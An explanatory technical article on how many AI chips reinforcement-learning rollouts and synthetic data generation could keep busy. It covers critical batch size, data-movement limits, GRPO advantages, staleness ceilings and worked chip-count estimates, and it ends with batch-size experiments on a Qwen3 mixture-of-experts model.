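# Rollouts and synthetic data as uses for pooled computing power in AI training

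## How models are trained, and why a single pretraining run can use only so many chips

Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Both stages run on specialised AI chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100, and developers have improved models largely by using more computation in training.

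No developer uses more than a fraction of the chips that exist. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. OpenAI then had access to about 1.7 million, or roughly 10 to 15 percent of the chips in operation. The largest single data center, Meta's Prometheus, had 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, according to Epoch AI's data, which projected 1.1 million for Colossus 2 that July. With some qualifications, someone who pooled a large share of the world's AI chips could not use them all to pretrain one model, because of how a model learns from its data.

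### The gradient update

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During pretraining, it is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The loss measures how far these predictions are from the actual text. The training software then computes the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss. A gradient update changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset each time would be too slow, so each update uses a batch, which is a sample of the data. Updates happen one after another because each starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

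The work within a single update divides well among chips. Under data parallelism, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The chips then exchange and average their gradients, so that every copy makes the same change to its weights. At every update, each copy has to receive roughly two numbers per parameter, however few examples each chip has processed.

Large models do not fit on one chip, so each copy occupies a group of chips. Developers can give different layers to different chips (pipeline parallelism) or split individual matrices across chips (tensor parallelism), which requires the chips to synchronize after every one or two matrix multiplications. In mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only some of the weights, they can also place different experts on different chips. Falcon-180B used pipeline and tensor parallelism to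 train on 4,096 GPUs, which held 64 copies of the model. Each copy had eight pipeline stages, and each stage was spread over eight GPUs.

Adding more copies requires either splitting the same batch into smaller slices or enlarging the batch. With smaller slices, the chips soon spend more time exchanging data than computing.

### The critical batch size

Enlarging the batch speeds up training only up to a point. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. When batches are small enough that noise dominates, one update on a doubled batch achieves about as much as two updates on the original size, so twice as many chips can finish the run in about half the time. When batches are large, two random batches yield nearly the same gradient, so averaging them improves the update very little.

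McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Let K(B) be the number of updates a run needs to reach a given level of performance with batch size B. Then

K(B) = Kmin (1 + Bcrit/B)

where Kmin is the number of updates the run would need even with an unlimited batch, and Bcrit is the critical batch size. Multiplying K(B) by B gives the number of examples the run consumes, Kmin (B + Bcrit), which keeps growing with the batch. At B = Bcrit the run takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of data.

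Take a run with Kmin = 10,000 updates and Bcrit = 1,000 examples.

| Batch size | Updates needed | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion |

If the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch, each update takes about the same time, so the length of the run is roughly proportional to the middle column. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples takes ten times as many chips and shortens the run by a factor of five and a half. The next tenfold increase shortens it by another 45 percent. The one after that shortens it by only 8 percent and uses nine times as much computation.

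McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents, retuning the learning rate (the size of each step) for each batch size. The formula fitted most of the training runs well. Critical batch sizes ranged from 20 images for a very simple task to at least 10 million observations for the video game Dota 2. They also rose during training, typically by a factor of ten or more, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays about the same.

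More recent work on language models still finds a limit on useful batch size, but the 2018 paper's method of estimating Bcrit from the noise in the gradient seems unreliable. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured Bcrit directly on two models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They continued training from each saved checkpoint with various batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did not leave the loss noticeably higher. As training progressed, the critical batch size rose quickly from near zero and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or some 17 million tokens. The noise-based estimate was several orders of magnitude too low.

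Model size made little difference in those measurements. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) likewise found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and hardly at all with the number of parameters, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reached much the same result from a different scaling law. A larger model therefore allows a larger batch mainly when it is trained on more data.

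A more serious objection concerns the formula's shape. Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of a run (the "warmup-stable-decay" schedule), and Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that the formula fails in that constant phase. The formula implies that a larger batch always needs more data to reach a given loss. In their runs, on models of up to 1 billion parameters, this was true at first, but for low enough losses the larger batches needed less data. Their replacement equation still has a minimum number of updates that no batch size can get below, which is the part that matters for pooled computing. The numbers in the table are a fair guide to the shape of the trade-off at large batches, but a less reliable guide to the best batch size for a real run.

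### Data movement and latency

Training runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and methods go out of date. Since a run also needs a minimum number of updates, a developer who wants to finish sooner has to make each update faster. Spreading each update over more chips can help, but the time it takes to move data within and between chips limits the speedup.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimated how large a training run can get before its chips become substantially less efficient. Testing this directly would have required millions of GPUs, so they built a theoretical model and a simulator that searches through the possible ways of dividing a run among chips. They fixed the duration at three months and measured the size of a run in FLOP (floating point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). Their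 threshold was the point where each chip achieves less than 80 percent of what it could sustain working alone. With H100s, runs reach this threshold at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models, which use all their weights on every token, and at about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for sparse, mixture-of-experts models.

Performing 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would take about 2.5 million H100s running at their peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 6 million running at 40 percent of peak. Either number is far more than any one site holds, but well below the total stock of 20 million.

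Past this threshold, extra chips still help, but by less and less. While bandwidth (the amount of data the links carry per second) is the bottleneck, utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. In the cube-root case, eight times the chips would do four times the work. When latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives, becomes the main bottleneck, adding chips no longer increases the amount of work done.

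Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plainer account of the same research, derives this "latency wall" from the minimum time each update takes. A common rule of thumb is to train a model with N parameters on 20N tokens, so a run with batches of B tokens needs 20N/B updates. In each update, the data has to pass forwards and then backwards through all the layers in order. Each layer requires two matrix multiplications in each direction, and each multiplication adds a delay of about 9 microseconds. An update to a 120-layer model therefore takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds, and about 1.8 billion such updates fit into three months. With batches of 4 million tokens, that is enough to train a model of roughly 400 trillion parameters, using 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding more chips would not make a larger run possible in that time.

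Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their closed-form estimates of these ceilings are good only to within one or two orders of magnitude. The biggest uncertainty is again the critical batch size. Their baseline has it growing with the sixth root of training compute. If it grows with the cube root instead, as researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported, the efficient range for dense models extends to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, a figure Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call rather optimistic. Epoch AI got 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP using the growth law from the 2024 study of critical batch sizes. Better hardware would also raise the ceiling, but mainly if several improvements were combined. Cutting all latencies tenfold moves the dense threshold to 10²⁹ FLOP, and also linking every chip at the speeds now found only within a server moves it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Cost may well limit training runs before these ceilings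 do, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

Distance between sites is a fairly small obstacle if the cables connecting them have enough capacity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on about 3.7 million newer GPUs at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The run would take about 100 days and 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each update. A signal would cross the network in 24 milliseconds. Exchanging the gradients of a 72-trillion-parameter model would take about 220 milliseconds if each link carried 6 petabits per second, about thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers.

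This does not overturn the 2024 ceilings. The hypothetical model is sparse, and the run is just below the threshold for sparse models. The analysis also assumes that coordination within each site is already solved, although most of the difficulty in the earlier work lay there. It relies on a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, extrapolated from much smaller runs, whereas DeepSeek-V3 trained with batches of at most 63 million. The result also applies only to purpose-built sites on dedicated fiber. Epoch AI calculates that over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second with a 100-millisecond delay, a site could send the gradients of a model with only 560 million parameters in under a second. Someone who pooled existing chips in their current locations would mostly have these slower connections.

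Epoch AI chose pure pretraining as a worst case. Its analysts expect that in practice much of such a cluster would be used for reinforcement learning and producing synthetic data, which are easier to spread out.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose results a program or a model can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The policy is the current version of the model being trained. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including its reasoning and any tool use. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical training step, outlined below.

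1. The software samples a set of P problems, say 128.
2. Rollout workers, machines that each run a copy of the policy, generate a group of G rollouts for every problem. With G = 8 that makes 1,024.
3. A verifier scores each rollout, in the simplest case with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The software turns the scores into advantages, numbers that express how much better or worse a rollout did than some baseline.
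5. The trainer, the set of chips that computes gradient updates, changes the weights so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
6. The trainer sends the new weights to the rollout workers (weight synchronization), and the next step begins.

The baseline in step 4 differs between methods. An older one, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well the policy will do. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, dispenses with the second model and compares each rollout with the others on the same problem:

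advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight rollouts reach the right answer. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six, a third as strongly. Rarer outcomes get larger advantages, positive or negative, so if seven of the eight had succeeded, each success would have received only +0.38 and the one failure −2.65.

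Now suppose that all eight rollouts succeed. Every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero), and so is the gradient from this group. The advantages and gradient are also zero if all eight fail. In either case, the workers have used computation to generate eight rollouts, but the rewards don't change the policy.

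Groups are often uniform, meaning that all their rollouts succeed or all fail, when problems are too easy or too hard for the policy. If the policy solves a problem half the time, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight are uniform. The share rises to 43 percent at a success rate of 90 percent, and to 92 percent at a success rate of 1 percent. Many training systems therefore discard uniform groups and generate more until the batch is full, and Li and colleagues also favor problems that the policy solves about half the time. Batch size in reinforcement learning therefore means the number of rollouts that go into one gradient update after this filtering, and the workers may have to generate far more.

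Workers can keep generating rollouts with old weights while the trainer computes the next update, but this introduces some staleness. Staleness is the number of updates by which the weights used to generate a rollout lag the current ones. There is a critical batch size here too. In the GRPO runs of Li and colleagues, learning per rollout held up at 8,192 rollouts per update but had worsened at 16,384.

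### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training text, or a set of training tasks, that a model has written. A developer might have an existing model rephrase web pages, write textbook chapters on given topics, or solve problems and keep the solutions that pass a check. Training one model on another's outputs to pass on its abilities is called distillation. The machines that generate the data don't need to communicate with each other. Each holds a copy of the generating model, works through its own list of prompts and sends back text. The generating model usually stays fixed, so no one has to distribute new weights. The finished text then goes into ordinary training, with batches and gradient updates. The critical batch size grows with the amount of data, so the number of updates can grow more slowly than the dataset. If the critical batch size rises with roughly the square root of the dataset,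 as the published fits suggest, four times the data permits batches twice as large, and the run needs twice as many updates instead of four times as many.

### Independent and dependent work

| Work | Can machines do it separately? | What has to travel |
|---|---|---|
| Writing synthetic data | Yes, prompt by prompt | Prompts and finished text |
| Generating rollouts | Yes, rollout by rollout | Problems and finished rollouts, plus new weights from time to time |
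| Scoring rollouts | Yes | Rollouts and scores |
| Computing GRPO advantages | By group, once all its scores are in | A handful of numbers |
| Computing one gradient | In parts, with an exchange at every update | Gradients as large as the model |
| Making successive updates | No | The weights from the update before |

The upper rows are parallel compute, work that different machines can do at the same time, which suits a pool of scattered chips. The last row is sequential compute. The gradient calculation falls between the two. It can be divided among many chips, but those chips must be closely connected, so in reinforcement learning it usually stays on the trainer while the rollout workers can be elsewhere. How many workers one trainer can keep busy depends on how long the rollouts take and how quickly the trainer processes them.

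Generating a rollout is also sequential, because the model writes one token at a time and each token depends on those before it. A pool of a million machines can therefore produce a million rollouts at once, but it cannot finish any one of them much sooner than a single well-equipped machine would.

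## Calculating how many chips rollouts and synthetic data can keep busy

This section roughly estimates how many chips the parallel work around a trainer can keep busy. The estimate depends on the compute needed to generate a token and to train on one, the number of rollouts in each update, and the time each rollout takes. The inputs here are round numbers chosen for illustration. Some are close to figures from real systems, but the results could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

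### The cost of a token

A model with N active parameters (the weights that each token passes through) performs about 2N operations to generate one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, with 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass, because the backward pass computes gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture from 2026, uses this accounting for pretraining, reinforcement learning and everyday use of a model. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones, which becomes a large part of the computation in very long texts.

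For a model with 32 billion active parameters, generating a token takes 64 billion operations and training on it takes 192 billion. Based on these numbers alone, a reinforcement learning run would need three trainer chips for every rollout chip. In practice, generation takes up most of the time. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a report on Alibaba's training system ROLL Flash, puts its share at over 70 percent in earlier systems. Generation uses chips inefficiently, and many rollouts never reach the trainer.

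### Why generation is slow

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* explains that the time a calculation takes on a chip depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic and how fast it reads from memory. A trainer has the complete text, so it can process thousands of tokens at once and use each weight it reads from memory on all of them. A rollout worker writes one token at a time, so for a single rollout it reads every active weight at each step and uses each for only two operations. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units sit idle nearly all the time.

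Running many rollouts at once uses a chip more efficiently, because it can use each reading of the weights for all of them. When Li and colleagues quadrupled the batch in a PPO run from 256 to 1,024 rollouts on the same hardware, the time to collect a batch rose only from 39 to 68 seconds. But when they doubled the batch in a GRPO run, the time for a gradient update doubled. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found that the tokens per second generated by a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous rollouts, up to 128.

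Memory size limits this remedy. For each rollout the worker stores a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that the model does not have to compute them again. The cache grows with every token, and the rollouts cannot share it as they share the weights. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), it can rival the model itself in size. The worker also has to read all the caches at every step. Following Dwarkesh Podcast, the time for one step is the larger of the arithmetic time and the memory time:

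step time = max( 2bN/F , (W + bS)/M )

where b is the number of rollouts running together, F the chips' operations per second, W the size of the weights in bytes, S the average size of a rollout's cache, and M the number of bytes the chips can read per second.

Suppose eight H100s share one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model and run 128 rollouts, or 16 per chip. The weights take 64 gigabytes. If the cache takes 130 kilobytes per token, a rollout that has reached 25,000 of its 50,000 tokens needs 3.25 gigabytes, and all 128 need 416 gigabytes. The eight chips can read about 27 terabytes per second, so reading all 480 gigabytes to generate one more token for every rollout takes 18 milliseconds. Each rollout therefore generates about 55 tokens per second. The arithmetic for that step takes about 1 millisecond, so the arithmetic units are idle about 94 percent of the time.

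Measured speeds are of the same order. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, gives total speeds on one H100 of about 1,200 tokens per second for a 32-billion-parameter model and 6,300 for a 7-billion-parameter model. At the larger model's speed, 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each would take one chip 3.7 hours. The example below is a little cautious, as it assumes 16 rollouts per chip at 50 tokens per second each, or 800 in total.

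A developer with chips to spare could put fewer rollouts on each one. Each step would then be faster because there is less cache to read, but each chip would produce fewer tokens. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) therefore focuses on improving memory and reducing the delay between chips, and very little on arithmetic speed.

### Discarded rollouts

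*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) reports several training runs on software-engineering tasks. One run launched more rollouts than it needed and trained on those that finished first, so that a few slow ones would not hold up the batch. It discarded the other 60 percent, so it started 2.5 rollouts for every one it kept. In another run, with a different model, all 16 rollouts succeeded for 55 percent of the problems. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts that all succeed, so this run had to generate about 2.2 rollouts for each useful one. A run with both kinds of waste would need to generate about 5.6 for each useful one.

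A system may also discard rollouts because they are too old. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a small model, the system rejected 33.9 percent of rollouts with an age limit of four updates, 10.7 percent with a limit of six, and none with a limit of eight.

Counting rollouts can overstate the chip time they use, because a rollout that the system stops halfway uses less than one that runs to the end.

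### The number of chips

Let B be the number of rollouts the trainer keeps for each update, and f the number the workers generate for each one kept. Let D be the duration of a rollout, t the time between updates, and c the number of rollouts that run at once per chip.

The trainer uses B rollouts every t seconds, so the workers have to start Bf rollouts in the same time. Each one remains in progress for D seconds. The number in progress at any moment is therefore the rate at which they start, Bf/t, multiplied by D. Dividing by c gives the number of chips:

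rollout chips = B f (D/t) / c

With more chips than this, the workers produce rollouts faster than the trainer can use them. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that then holds back new problems until the queue shrinks, which leaves the surplus chips idle. With fewer chips, the trainer has to wait for rollouts. The whole system runs at the speed of the slower stage, which *AREAL-DTA* (2026) expresses as a formula.

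The trainer's size follows from the cost per token. If a rollout has L tokens and each trainer chip achieves U useful operations per second, then

trainer chips = 6 N B L / (t U)

*MCP-Universe RL* (2026) reports 572 seconds per update on software-engineering tasks, a reference point for the time between updates in this example. The example's other inputs follow.

| Input | Value | Reason for choosing it |
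|---|---|---|
| B, rollouts kept per update | 8,192 | Learning per rollout held up to this size in Li and colleagues' GRPO runs |
| f, generated per one kept | 4 | Between the 2.5 and 5.6 worked out above |
| L, tokens per rollout | 50,000 | A long reasoning task |
| Speed of one rollout | 50 tokens per second | The memory calculation above |
| c, rollouts at once per chip | 16 | The same calculation |
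| t, time between updates | 600 seconds | Close to the 572 seconds of *MCP-Universe RL* |
| N, active parameters | 32 billion | A medium-sized model |
| U, useful speed of a trainer chip | 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second | About 30 percent of an H100's peak |

A rollout of 50,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second lasts 1,000 seconds. The workers start 8,192 × 4 = 32,768 rollouts for each update, so 32,768 × 1,000/600, or about 54,600, are in progress at any moment. At 16 rollouts per chip, they occupy about 3,400 chips. The trainer processes 8,192 × 50,000 = 410 million tokens per update, which takes 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. To finish in 600 seconds, it needs about 440 chips.

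So there are nearly eight rollout chips for each trainer chip, and 89 percent of all the chips could be away from the trainer's site. The ratio comes from f and the speeds of the two kinds of chip. A trainer chip processes about 1,560 tokens a second and a rollout chip produces 800, so with f = 4 the ratio is 4 × 1,560/800 = 7.8. Batch size, rollout length and the time between updates don't change the ratio because they affect both sides equally.

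The example's assumption about the trainer's speed is fairly generous. In Chen and colleagues' run that discarded 60 percent of its rollouts, the trainer reached only 10.5 percent of its chips' peak speed. At that rate, the example would need about 1,250 trainer chips, and the ratio would fall below three.

Rollouts can also need machines besides the chips. A coding task needs at least one sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model can run programs, for every rollout in progress, so the example needs about 54,600 sandboxes. When Chen and colleagues used 960, some took an hour to start. The cause was a limit on their account with the provider, and larger numbers worked once the provider raised it.

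### The staleness limit

A developer who wants to use more than 3,400 rollout chips can enlarge the trainer so that updates come more often. Doubling the trainer to 880 chips cuts the time between updates to 300 seconds, can keep 6,800 rollout chips busy and halves the length of the run. But each rollout spans 3.3 updates instead of 1.7, so the weights it started with are further out of date when it finishes.

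Training systems generally limit this staleness. *DORA* (2026) states the rule as a maximum number of updates, here called k. A rollout that starts with the newest weights is D/t updates old when it ends, so D/t can be at most about k. Putting k in place of D/t gives a ceiling:

maximum rollout chips = B f k / c

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses k = 8 by default, which makes the ceiling in the example 8,192 × 4 × 8/16, or about 16,400 chips. To reach it, the trainer has to complete an update every 125 seconds, which takes about 2,100 chips. The run is then 4.8 times as fast as with 600-second updates.

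The formula no longer includes the duration of a rollout. If rollouts take twice as long, updates have to come half as often to keep staleness within the limit, so the same chips work twice as long on each update. Once a run has reached the ceiling, longer rollouts therefore add chip-hours to each update but do not create work for more chips.

Real systems apply the limit slightly differently. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts another rollout only if the total number started would not exceed B(i + k + 1), where B is the number of rollouts per update and i is the number of updates completed. The trainer has already used Bi of them, so at most k + 1 batches can be in progress or waiting. Lu and colleagues arrive at the same bound for their buffer. The extra batch would raise the ceiling in the example from 16,400 to 18,400 chips.

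Time spent waiting in the queue also lowers the number of chips that rollouts can keep busy, because it uses up part of the allowed staleness, k, and leaves less for generation. *Stale but Stable* (2026) separates the updates that pass while a rollout is being written from those that pass while it waits in the queue, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) makes a similar division.

Uneven lengths matter more. The ceiling assumes that all rollouts take equally long, whereas Lu and colleagues note that the longest responses can be more than 20 times as long as the median. Piché and colleagues give a formula for the worst case. In the notation used here, and without discarded rollouts, it is

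maximum staleness = chips × c × (longest length / average length) / B

In one example, 44 rollout chips each run 192 rollouts, and the longest rollouts are twice the average length. The oldest rollouts are more than 130 updates behind with batches of 128, but only about 8 behind with batches of 2,048. In the main example, if the longest rollouts are four times the average length, the ceiling falls from 16,400 chips to 4,100, barely above the number in use at 600 seconds per update. The developer can keep the higher ceiling by discarding the slowest rollouts, but then the policy seldom learns from its longest attempts.

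Measurements on small clusters fit this account. When Lu and colleagues increased a run from 16 to 128 GPUs, it went 7.6 times as fast with a model that averaged 11,000 tokens per response. With a model that averaged 2,000 tokens, the chips were much less busy, as the formula predicts for small D. They also found that a run needed a larger staleness allowance to reach full speed when responses were longer, and a smaller one when batches were larger. Fu and colleagues report that speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 512. None of these tests used close to the thousands of chips in the example.

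### New weights in the middle of a rollout

The limit loosens if workers can change weights without restarting their rollouts. In Piché and colleagues' system, each worker pauses briefly to load new weights, then continues every unfinished rollout from the next token. The first tokens of a long rollout may then come from weights that are eight updates old by the time they reach the trainer, and the last from nearly current weights. If the tokens are spread evenly over the rollout, their average age is about half that of the oldest. A limit of eight on the average would therefore allow D/t to reach about 16, doubling the ceiling to about 32,800 chips.

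Whether a developer can use this room depends on the staleness rule. ROLL Flash measures staleness from the model version that began the rollout, so loading new weights mid-rollout does not change the formal limit, though it may make a higher limit safe. *T1* (2026) describes a stricter system for long tasks, in which no request to the model spans two versions and staleness is always exactly one. The libraries in Hugging Face's survey range from those that swap weights between two tokens to those that wait for all current rollouts to finish.

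Changing the weights mid-rollout leaves the key-value cache holding results from the old weights. Fu and colleagues' workers discard the cache and recompute it, while Piché and colleagues keep it to save time. In agent tasks, the state of the environment also carries over. Chen and colleagues point out that a new version of the policy may have to continue in a sandbox full of an older version's half-finished edits, which it might never have made itself. They suspect this contributed to the low success rate in one of their runs.

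### What would raise the ceiling

The ceiling depends on k, the batch size, the share of rollouts the system discards, and the number of rollouts that fit on a chip.

A larger batch raises it in direct proportion, but 8,192 was already the largest that worked well for Li and colleagues.

Discarding more rollouts also keeps more chips busy, but the extra work isn't always useful. Rollouts that the system rejects for being too old are wasted, while searching for a rare success on a hard problem can be worthwhile. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, few groups of eight rollouts contain a success, so the workers have to generate about 13 rollouts for each one the trainer can use. A large pool could include problems this hard, which a small one would have to leave out.

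Larger models have the greatest effect because their weights and caches take up more memory, so each chip handles fewer rollouts. The two speeds in Hugging Face's survey suggest that tokens per chip fall roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many active parameters would average 1.6 rollouts per chip at the same 50 tokens per second, with each copy of the model split across several chips.

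| Case | Rollout chips, 600 s per update | Trainer chips, 600 s per update | Ceiling on rollout chips, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 3,400 | 440 | 16,400 |
| Longest rollouts four times the average | 3,400 | 440 | 4,100 |
| Batch of 16,384 | 6,800 | 870 | 32,800 |
| Hard problems, f = 13 | 11,000 | 440 | 53,000 |
| 320 billion active parameters | 34,000 | 4,400 | 164,000 |
| Hard problems and 320 billion parameters | 111,000 | 4,400 | 530,000 |

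In the last row, the number of rollout chips approaches that in the largest data center of mid-2026, and the trainer has about 21,000 chips at the ceiling. That is a large use for scattered chips, but one such run would still occupy under 3 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents in existence, and 12 of every 13 rollouts would be wasted.

### Tasks that take hours or days

Extra chips cannot shorten the time a task takes from beginning to end. Lu and colleagues show that K workers can generate Q rollouts in a time of at most

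(Q/K) × average duration + longest duration

Adding workers shrinks the first term but not the second. Slides for *AReaL* illustrate the problem with a batch in which most rollouts take ten minutes and one takes two hours. If the trainer waits for all of them, the update takes two hours.

A staleness allowance lets several updates happen during one rollout. Updates must still be at least D/k apart, so there can be at most k × (1 month)/D updates in a month.

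| Duration of each rollout | Shortest time between updates, k = 8 | Most updates in 30 days, k = 8 | Most updates if the trainer waits for every rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 125 seconds | 20,700 | 2,600 |
| 1 hour | 7.5 minutes | 5,760 | 720 |
| 1 day | 3 hours | 240 | 30 |
| 1 week | 21 hours | 34 | 4 |

Piché and colleagues ran their main experiments for 1,000 updates, which would take more than four months at 240 updates a month. Developers seldom let a training run last longer than six months, so a run made up entirely of day-long tasks could complete about 1,440 updates, however many chips the developer had.

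Those updates would also use much more computing power. At the ceiling of 16,400 rollout chips, an update every three hours uses about 49,000 chip-hours of generation, compared with 570 when rollouts last 1,000 seconds. The true figure depends on how much of the day the model spends generating tokens. If it writes 50 tokens a second throughout, it produces 4.3 million tokens, and the cache for them would leave room for far fewer rollouts on each chip. If it spends most of the day waiting for a program to finish, the worker can move the cache to cheaper memory and run other rollouts in the meantime. One of Chen and colleagues' runs reserved a terabyte on each server for caches moved this way.

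Faster decoding would relieve only part of the limit. Piché and colleagues observe that with abundant computing power, learning speed depends on the shortest possible generation time and on delays in the environment. Generating 500 tokens a second instead of 50 would cut 24 hours of generation to 2.4, but a laboratory measurement or a long simulation would take as long as before. Developers can also try to avoid the wait by scoring intermediate steps, so that the policy learns before the whole task is complete. Chen and colleagues mention reward models that score each turn. This helps only where a verifier can assess early whether the work is going well.

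### Synthetic data

Staleness doesn't limit how many chips can generate synthetic data from a fixed model, as it does with rollouts. The trainer can use the text at any later time, so a slow machine causes no delay. If a developer wants each new version of the model to write the next round of data, the developer has to send out weights, but only once per round.

The total number of tokens links the generating chips to the trainer. At the speeds in the main example, one trainer chip can process the output of about two generating chips if the developer keeps all the text, or about 20 if only one token in ten passes the quality checks. If the text also comes from a model with ten times as many active parameters as the one in training, the number rises to nearly 200.

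A large pool would generate an ordinary dataset very quickly. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 640 billion tokens. If one generated token in ten is kept, 16,400 chips could produce the 640 billion in under six days and a million chips in a little over two hours. Training on them would still take 440 trainer chips about 11 days. Adding generating chips would not shorten the training, but adding trainer chips would, up to the limits on batch size and data movement that apply to any pretraining run.

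To keep all 20 million H100-equivalents generating text for a month at these speeds, a developer would have to retain about 4 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or roughly 6,500 times the rule-of-thumb dataset for this model, and use a million trainer chips to process them in the same month. Long before then, the developer would be limited by how much a model can still learn from more synthetic text.

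## Experiments on batch size: where more rollouts per update stop helping

The number of rollout chips a training run can keep busy is proportional to its batch size. The examples above used 8,192 rollouts per update as the largest useful batch, but that figure comes from a single set of runs, and the limit may differ for other models and tasks. In 2026 several groups tested this by training the same model repeatedly with different batch sizes.

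### The Tencent runs

Li and colleagues, who found the 8,192 limit, work on the Hunyuan models at the Chinese company Tencent. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters of which about 3 billion are active, on 4,853 mathematics problems, after removing those the model always or never solved. They generated 8 rollouts per problem, varied the number of problems per update from 64 to 4,096, and used each batch for a single gradient update. They measured progress by having the model attempt every problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, 32 times. The target was an average of 77 percent correct.

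A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so the trainer can safely use a higher learning rate. Li and colleagues followed a common rule for Adam, the optimizer they used:

learning rate = 10⁻⁶ × √(problems per update / 128)

Under this rule, a batch four times as large gets a learning rate twice as high.

| Problems per update | Rollouts per update | Updates to target | Rollouts to target | Score at that point | Hours |
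|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 78.8% | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 77.5% | 11.9 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 76.7% | 9.5 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 78.6% | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 77.2% | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 79.6% | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 78.0% | 14.0 |

As the batch grew from 128 to 1,024 problems per update, the number of updates fell from 120 to 15 and the number of rollouts stayed the same, so parallel work replaced sequential work one for one. At 2,048 and 4,096 problems, training took 60 percent more rollouts. On the same hardware, the hours first fell as the batch grew, because chips generate text more efficiently when they run more rollouts at once, and then rose because of the extra rollouts.

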